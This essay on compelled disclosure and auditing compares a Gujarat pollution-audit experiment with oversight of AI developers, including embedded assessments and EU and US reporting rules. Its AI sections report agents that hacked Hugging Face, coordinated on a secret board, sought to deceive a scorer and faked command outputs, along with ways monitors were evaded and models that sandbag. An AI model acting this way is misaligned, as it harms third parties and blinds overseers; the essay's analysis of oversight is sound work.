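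Case data are more informative about the cost of discovery than about settlement. Kakalik and colleagues (1998) analysed thousands of American federal cases from the early 1990s in *Discovery Management*. In 38 percent of ordinary civil cases, lawyers spent no time on discovery. Some courts had begun to require each side to hand over basic information without a request, but Kakalik and colleagues found no strong evidence that this changed lawyers' hours or the length of cases. Litigants in all these courts had a right to discovery, so the comparison cannot show how many cases would settle without it.

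That requirement's later history fits the theory rather well. A 1993 federal rule required parties to identify documents relevant to the disputed facts, including those harmful to their own case, before anyone asked. Many lawyers objected to helping the other side, and many district courts opted out. Since 2000, the rule has covered only material a party may use to support its own case. Parties have a reason to produce that material anyway, and an opponent who wants the harmful documents has to request them.

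### Auditors whom the plants did not choose

The most informative experiment on compelled disclosure took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. They assigned the change at random, so the study had a proper control group, which is rare in this area.

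Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. As written, the rules combined a search with a duty to create evidence, and the penalties looked severe. A plant that failed to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose his certificate.

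But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Some plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues left 240 under the usual system and put 233 under a new one for two years:

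- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks happened but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

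Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at control plants, which showed that the usual audits were unreliable. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of control plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles in the air, with 73 percent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. If plants had produced the cluster just below the limit by cleaning up just enough to comply, it would have appeared in the back-checks too.

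For all pollutants together, the new system removed most of the false reports.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The table can be used to estimate the share of violations that auditors reported under each system. Under the usual system, 44 percent of readings were really over the limit and auditors reported about 16 percent, or roughly a third of the violations. Under the new system, they reported about six in seven. If a plant saves 100 by leaving its waste untreated, the expected fine for a reported violation has to be about 290 to deter it under the usual system, but only about 116 under the new one. These reporting shares are net figures, since auditors may also have reported some violations that did not exist.

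Many audit firms worked under both the old and new systems, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central pool paid it than when the plant did. Its skill and professional standards were presumably the same in both places, so the difference must come largely from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors choosing the new system.

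Duflo and colleagues introduced the reform as a package, so it is harder to say which part mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody back-checked their work, auditors could take the higher pay and report no more accurately. Without random assignment, they would still compete for plants that want lenient reports. The accuracy bonus probably had some effect of its own. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely readings vary), compared with the trend and the control group. But nobody randomised the date, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

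Better reports also led to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate partly reflects extreme readings from a few very dirty control plants. Capping those readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues have reasons to think the readings were genuine.

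The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed in this survey. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, but not enough to comply, while plants slightly over the limit did little. Plants responded to a truthful report only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of those against plants under one and a half times the limit.

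Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they count only part of the cost of cleaning up. They followed the plants for only two years, and the colleges that did the back-checks might eventually have begun to collude with auditors. Plants also knew audit dates in advance and could run their filters on those days.

The reform did not lead more plants to submit audits. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of plants under the new system filed none, much as before. Some had closed or claimed that the rule did not apply to them, while others risked a penalty. Among plants that did file, the measured fall in pollution was smaller and statistically insignificant, which Duflo and colleagues interpret as a sign that especially dirty plants under the usual system tended not to file. More honest auditing could not affect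 plants that never submitted a report, and the regulator did not reliably use its power to shut them down.

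## What does inside access to AI developers add?

A rule required plants in Gujarat to admit auditors, whereas the AI developers that outsiders examined from within in 2026 had invited them and helped decide what they would look at. What such visits add depends on how much the companies already reveal.

### What developers publish by choice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company discloses a specific item, such as the sources of its training data. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers collected public information about the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

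The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed many indicators and added companies in 2025, so part of the fall may come from those changes. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one. The companies resemble the sellers who prove only that their quality is at least 1/2, because that is enough for the buyer to accept their product.

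The companies reveal least about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Outsiders know that a developer has figures for its computing power, so disclosure costs, such as competitors learning from the figures, explain its silence better than Dye's model does.

Companies are more open about tests of their models' capabilities and risks. But they often say too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests, and only some let outsiders evaluate a model before its release. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests, even though a model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability being tested.

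In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether readers could check 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. Readers could check 21 percent, or about 13 claims. Most of the others failed because the wording was ambiguous, the test was not fully described, or readers had no access to the material they needed. The sample was small and the criteria were Chaudhury's own. A claim that nobody can check may be true, but it is close to what Bull and Watson call a cheap document, because a developer could publish it whether or not it was true.

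*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a much larger sample of more than 100,000 published test results. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and measure, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in about half of cases.

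Developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, many taken from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Low scores are perhaps natural in a young field, but vague wording is a separate problem. In many frameworks, companies write that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will act "as appropriate". Even an auditor with access to every file could hardly show that a company had broken such a promise.

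### Evidence that the developer has not read

Some facts stay unpublished because the company does not know them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. The agents had coordinated on a secret message board, which OpenAI first disclosed on 5 August. Agents had been using similar unsanctioned boards in training since May.

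OpenAI had records of what its agents were doing. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the attack began.

The theory in earlier sections mostly assumes that an agent knows what evidence it holds, but a company with millions of pages of machine-generated logs may not. A duty to report known incidents produces no report until somebody reads the relevant log, and a fine for concealment has no effect on a company that does not know it has something to conceal. A search can find the log whether the company is hiding it or has never read it.

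### What each kind of access can prove

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested AI models by sending them queries through an interface. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough.

A query can prove that a model is able to do something, such as write a working program to break into a computer. If the model fails, the tester learns much less, because it may have the ability without showing it. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to, can deliberately underperform in tests and evade monitors designed to catch this. Some models never reach outside testers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

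An auditor with inside access can examine a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the values it computes while running). With the weights, she can retrain the model to bring out an ability it is not showing. She can also check whether the model she tested is the one the company later releases.

Copies saved during training can reveal behaviour that the finished model no longer shows. A model may show signs of scheming halfway through training and then learn to express its reasoning in innocent terms. OpenAI's o3 model also changed during training, with the rate at which it remarked that it might be in a test rising from 2 percent to over 20 percent. An auditor cannot learn from these copies how the company uses the model or what it does to contain it.

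Logs and internal test results show what the company's models have done and what its own tests found, including results it did not publish. The damaging record in version B is evidence of this kind. When METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, Anthropic provided an unredacted copy, a draft internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees. A reviewer can learn a great deal from such material, but if the company chooses which documents to share, it is still disclosing voluntarily, only to a smaller audience.

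Access to staff and live systems lets an auditor test whether a safeguard works. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1 percent of certain internal traffic escaped monitoring, but the Hugging Face attack came from tests that the reasoning monitors did not cover. The percentage would be a good estimate of the share of dangerous activity missed only if that activity were spread evenly over all traffic. An auditor on the live system can run an agent and see whether the monitors detect it. Staff can tell her which records exist and where they think the gaps are, much as witnesses do in civil discovery. Their answers alone are cheap talk, but she can check them against the logs.

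| Access | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The model can do something | Whether it can do more than it showed |
| Weights and activations | The tested model is the released one; retraining brings out a hidden ability | How the company uses and contains the model |
| Logs and internal results | What happened and what the company's tests found | Anything that nobody recorded or handed over |
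| Staff and live systems | A safeguard works or fails today | Whether it worked last month or will next month |

An auditor with one of these kinds of access does not necessarily have the kinds above it in the table. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spoke to OpenAI's staff and read its agents' reasoning, but they could not query the model mainly responsible.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

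In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first one at a leading AI developer took place in March 2026, when METR tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring and security. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and made staff available to answer questions. A member of Anthropic's staff had suggested the exercise.

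Rein found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. For example, an agent could make the system much less likely to monitor its traffic by changing one setting, so that the system no longer recognised the traffic as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Another fault left subagents (agents started by other agents) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day. An outsider could not have found these faults by querying a model, because they were in the software around it.

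METR (2026) judged that none of the findings severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on sabotage risk. This gave readers some reason besides Anthropic's own word to believe the report's description of the company's monitoring.

The public learned less than Anthropic did. Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, and some of his colleagues received a redacted version. METR published a short notice in March and more detailed findings in May. The exercise covered only some of the monitoring systems, and the published account does not mention any test of whether staff act on alerts.

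### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate how its agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were originally due to spend two days there, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits so the investigators could deal with gaps in the data.

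OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tests that required them to break into programs and retrieve a hidden code from each. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in. They wrongly suspected that an automatic scorer would reject codes generated this way, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it.

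In Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked. An investigator needs the agents' reasoning as well as a record of their actions to establish such a motive. The reasoning also suggested that agents rarely wanted to deceive humans.

It is hard to say how much of this would have stayed private without the investigation. OpenAI had already disclosed the message board, and it published its own report on the same day as the investigators, but that report drew partly on the investigators' findings.

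The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Redwood Research's web version of the report (2026) gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July, although virtually all the data came from the last seven days. OpenAI said that agents had used unsanctioned boards since May and that its own infrastructure remained compromised after 13 July. The investigators did not examine those events, how well the company's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and repairs.

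These omissions matter more to a regulator than the number of days, because a regulator would want to know whether OpenAI could prevent another attack. The investigators had no mandate to answer that question. OpenAI's report discusses its safeguards, but Greenblatt and his colleagues did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

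The investigators also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because the system had reset or ended some runs early. More than 7 percent of transcripts contained false outputs, because agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The false outputs the investigators noticed were easy to spot, so they may have missed others.

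OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the report before publication. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Without that statement, readers would have to guess whether the deleted passages mattered. The investigators could vouch for those passages because they had read them, but not for data they never received.

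Both assessments were voluntary, but the two companies faced different pressures. The attack was already public when OpenAI invited the investigators, so a refusal might have looked like an admission that there was more to hide. If Anthropic had turned down its employee's proposal, outsiders would probably never have known. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company in that position can wait to allow an assessment until it expects a good result.

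OpenAI has since allowed a closer look at its safeguards. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour. They too found several new vulnerabilities.

### Promises of continuing access

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised a review team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators access similar to employees' access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

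Permanent access would solve several problems of a short visit. The company could no longer choose a convenient week, and evaluators could check whether it had repaired a fault and whether the repair still worked after the next change to its systems. But this access depends on public promises by the companies being evaluated. Each company can still decide what its promise covers and whether to keep it, so these promises are not commitments in the sense used in mechanism design.

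Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would make such promises more specific. The company would give evaluators any information they asked for unless it had a particular reason to refuse, which it would have to explain to them. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any deletion affected their conclusions.

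Their paper also mentions a possible exit clause, which would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Whether this would undermine the assessment depends on whether the public knows that it began. Suppose that results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that half of companies have been assessed. If assessments begin in secret, a company that withdraws looks the same as one that was never assessed and, as in Dye's model, only results above 0.414 appear. If each company has to announce that an assessment has begun, readers who notice that no report followed can tell which companies withdrew, and the argument for unraveling applies.

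How far readers can trust the evaluators also depends on their relationship to the company. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, which avoids the most obvious fault of the old system in Gujarat, but it still needed OpenAI's permission for access. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade auditors by who controls them, and reserve the highest grade for auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the audited company and have enforceable rights of access. An evaluator who works at the company's invitation does not meet this standard, even if unpaid.

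### When more evidence makes a worse report

A rational auditor is never worse off with extra evidence, because she can ignore whatever is irrelevant. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how well an AI auditor does this. The auditor, a small language model, read passages from 60 policy cases and wrote reports on what they required. Yoo kept the passages and instructions the same and changed only the supporting evidence.

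In one version, the evidence consisted of highlighted passages and notes on the text. In another, it described what happened inside a second language model as that model processed the passage. A third version combined the two. Human reviewers then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
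| Internal model evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone cited about ten items each, compared with about four for reports based on notes. They looked better documented, but the policy passage supported their claims less well. Adding internal evidence to the notes made reports slightly more useful, although the auditor misused some of that evidence in every case.

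In another version, Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from the wrong case, and it still cited almost ten items per report. In 39 of the 60 cases, the report was largely correct about the policy but relied heavily on irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who judged the reports by their conclusions or number of citations would not have noticed the problem.

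The experiment shows that an auditor can cite evidence without using it, much as receivers in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiments misjudged complex but truthful reports. It does not show that access to a model's internals is useless, because the task was to interpret a text that itself contained the answers. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is hiding an ability may need internal evidence much more. Larger models or human experts might also handle such evidence better.

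A regulator could also test an auditor by occasionally slipping irrelevant records into the files and seeing whether the auditor notices. This would serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat.

This problem arises in practice because AI companies hold so much evidence. The investigators at OpenAI had to examine 1.2 million message-board entries as well as the transcripts, and they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's usual prices.

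If the AI analyst resembles the system it examines, the two may also overlook the same things. Suppose that a company's monitor and an outside AI auditor each miss 30 percent of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same fault 9 percent of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 19.5 percent. More auditors of the same kind add little, because in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, n auditors with correlation ρ are worth only

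n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. A human who rechecks a sample of the transcripts, or an AI model from another developer, may therefore contribute more than many further copies of the same analyst.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Developers often have legitimate reasons to keep evidence private, since a competitor could copy a model from its weights and an attacker could learn from a description of its defences. Cryptography lets a developer prove some facts about a file without showing it.

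The simplest tool is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it. If a developer publishes the fingerprint of a test report in March and gives the report to an auditor in June, the auditor can check that nobody has altered it since March. A developer can also combine the fingerprints of thousands of records into one and give it to an outside witness. The developer can later prove that a particular record was among them without revealing the others.

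A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement about a hidden file is true without revealing anything else about the file. For example, a developer could prove that the model with a certain fingerprint scored at least 90 percent on a published test, while keeping the weights secret. A related approach uses special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which data.

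Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have tampered with it undetected. A system's own account of what it did ranks lowest, followed by logs that the developer controls. Records that an outsider has witnessed rank higher because nobody can change them afterwards without detection. The highest grade goes to records produced inside secure hardware or, as the technique matures, by cryptographic proof that a model produced a given output. Inside access does not raise the grade, because an auditor who can read every log on the developer's servers may still be reading logs that the developer could have edited.

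Such proofs suit version A, where a safe developer wants to show that it passed a demanding test. A proof that keeps the details from competitors also lowers the cost of disclosure. In the earlier example of costly disclosure, cutting the cost from 0.1 to 0.02 would reduce the share of silent sellers from 20 percent to 4 percent.

In version B, a safe developer still cannot prove that it has no damaging log, because a proof about the files it submits does not cover files it left out. But if the rules require every developer to record each test result as it happens and deposit the fingerprints with a witness, only a safe developer can prove that none of its entries reports a dangerous failure. This works like the numbered register, except that the regulator no longer has to read it. She must, however, define a dangerous failure precisely enough for a computer to recognise one.

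The proof also covers only what went into the register. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a web page checking system that stopped reading a page after about eight megabytes. It produced a correct fingerprint of the part it had read, which a reader could easily mistake for a fingerprint of the whole page. They want every important record to state whether the observation was complete, what population it came from, and what it left out.

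A false entry is harder to deal with. If a witness had held fingerprints of the Hugging Face transcripts, the fingerprints would have covered the agents' faked commands too, and later checks would have confirmed only that nobody had changed the transcripts. To discover that the commands were fake, an investigator would need a record that the agents could not influence, such as a network traffic log kept on another machine.

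## Which evidence can AI developers be made to show?

METR and Redwood Research read OpenAI's transcripts with OpenAI's permission, and European regulators also depended on developers' permission until August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while "four to five meetings" with Anthropic had not yet led to access to its Mythos model. The Commission could conclude little from this difference, because a company may have good security reasons to restrict access to a model that can break into computers.

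On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models and to test the models itself. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents, while the federal government relies on agreements.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
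| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Publish a summary of training data | Publication duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test the most capable models, keep records, report serious incidents | Duty to create evidence |
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Supply the documents and information the Commission requests | Ordered production |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Give the Commission access to a model | Search, limited to the model |
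| California AB 2013 | Post a summary of training data | Publication duty |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework | Publication duty |
| SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 | Report "critical safety incidents" | Duty to disclose to the state |
| Illinois' SB 315, from 2028 | Undergo an annual independent audit | Search, if the auditor chooses what to inspect |
| US federal testing agreements | Nothing that binds it | None |

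### Europe's powers

The strictest duties in the AI Act apply to models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, requires developers to evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. If a developer under these duties answers a request for test results by saying that it has none, it admits a violation.

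The Code of Practice asks developers to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, which the text of Article 55 does not require. The Code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that looked for an evaluator and could not find one. Developers may ignore the Code and show in other ways that they comply with the Act, though most of the relevant ones have signed it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, which goes further than the wording of Article 55.

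Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may order developers to produce the records that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). It must specify what it wants, why, and by when. Such an order works best on records that every developer should have. A broader question, such as how many incidents occurred, forces a developer with something to hide to lie instead of staying silent. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, but only if someone discovers the problem.

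The European Commission's *Article 92* sets out a limited power to search. The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, may evaluate a model if the answers it received were insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the new powers as among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

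But Article 92 gives access to the model, not to the developer's offices or files. In version B, the AI Office could run its own tests on a risky system and might find the danger that way, but it could not search the developer's files for the log and would have to request it under Article 91. EU competition law goes further and lets Commission officials enter a company's premises and examine its records.

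A developer can also refuse access and accept a fine. Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion expects to earn €2 billion from a model that the Commission would take off the market if it knew about a dangerous failure. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so a fine alone would leave concealment profitable even if detection were certain. But the Commission can also have the model withdrawn. If detection costs the developer both the €2 billion and the fine, concealment stops being profitable once the probability of detection reaches 2/2.6, or about 77 percent. The Commission's AI Office would probably struggle to detect failures that reliably, because it relies largely on the developer's own answers.

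Staffing limits what the office can check. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself.

### The first information requests

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal talks a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It used those powers within a month, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

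Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests three days later and describes two sets. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

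The request for summaries of training data is much easier to enforce. Every developer has training data and can summarize it, and anyone can see when a summary is missing, just as anyone can see a missing result in the register of clinical trials. Outsiders cannot see how well a company monitors its models, so they have more trouble telling whether its answer is complete.

The summer's incidents soon led to more specific questions. In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged them insufficient. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* dates a further round of questions to 6 November. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which affected Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies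 had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told reporters that both companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, as OpenAI was during the attack on Hugging Face.

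By December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to do so that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. One obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, which puts testing outside the Act, according to lawyers cited by Constantin. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The attack on Hugging Face began during testing, where the Commission's powers are weakest if the lawyers are right.

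### What counts as an incident

The American state laws also depend on a definition, that of a "critical safety incident". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI had a duty to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, but all three laws define the term identically, so the same analysis applies to each.

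Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The attack caused no such harm, so only the fourth category could apply. It covers models that deceive their own developer and has three conditions.

| Condition | Reason to think the attack meets it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
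| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen information | They may simply have used every means available, without trying to hide it |
| This happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was not meant to produce an attack on a real company | It was a test of offensive hacking, with safeguards switched off |
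| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents that can hack on their own could do more damage | Nobody was hurt, and most advances in ability raise the possible damage |

An incident must meet all three conditions. Arnold and Llerena think the third is the hardest to meet, and they conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

They wrote in July, before investigators at OpenAI found that agents had faked some output but had rarely aimed to deceive humans. Lawyers could use these findings to argue either that the first condition was met or that it wasn't. Under the state laws, a developer has to report only if the facts fit the definition, but in a case like this a regulator would need the report to learn the facts.

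Arnold and Llerena would rather base the duty on what would teach the government most about risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone is harmed. "Unexpected" still leaves much to the developer's judgment. A duty to report every break-in to somebody else's computer would leave less, and would be easier to enforce because the victim may notice. Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. A developer would therefore run a real risk of exposure if it hid such an incident, but very little if it privately decided that its model had not been "deceptive".

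Even a compelled report needs to contain little more than the date and a brief summary. A report that brief would not show how hard the test environment was to escape, whether earlier incidents should have warned the company, or how long the company took to notice. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers to ask for these details after a serious event. They also object to some state laws that restrict sharing what agencies learn about companies' internal use of models, because the federal government would have to deal with a threat to national security.

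SB 53's other main duty, to publish a safety framework, is weakened by the vague wording described earlier. The audits under SB 315 could cover more evidence, but the experience in Gujarat suggests that the results will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

### Testing by agreement

The US federal government has no power like Article 92. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were never released. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so testers can look for dangerous abilities that an ordinary user would not see.

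This may be better access than the AI Office has had so far. But the companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI cannot demand documents, require a company to submit a model or block a release. A 2026 executive order also relies on developers choosing to provide limited access for a short period before release. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too and adds no power to compel. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that accountability also requires standards, independent evaluation and some way to check conduct against those standards. The distinction between voluntary review and accountability is sound, although BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in the conclusion.

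Voluntary testing could still reveal a lot if outsiders knew who had refused. Once a company releases a model, everyone knows it had a model to submit, so skipping the test would look bad. This pressure is much weaker for a model that a company uses only internally, like the research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, because outsiders may not know the model exists.

Companies have other reasons to cooperate. Several draft bills would make testing compulsory, and in June 2026 the government took export control action after concerns about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest models. But government pressure does not reliably reward companies for being candid. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, not for withholding evidence.

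### Whether the document answers the question

A developer can comply fully with a disclosure law without revealing what lawmakers wanted to know. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three such gaps in training data disclosure laws: between a law's purpose and what it requires, between the requirement and its enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in behaviour.

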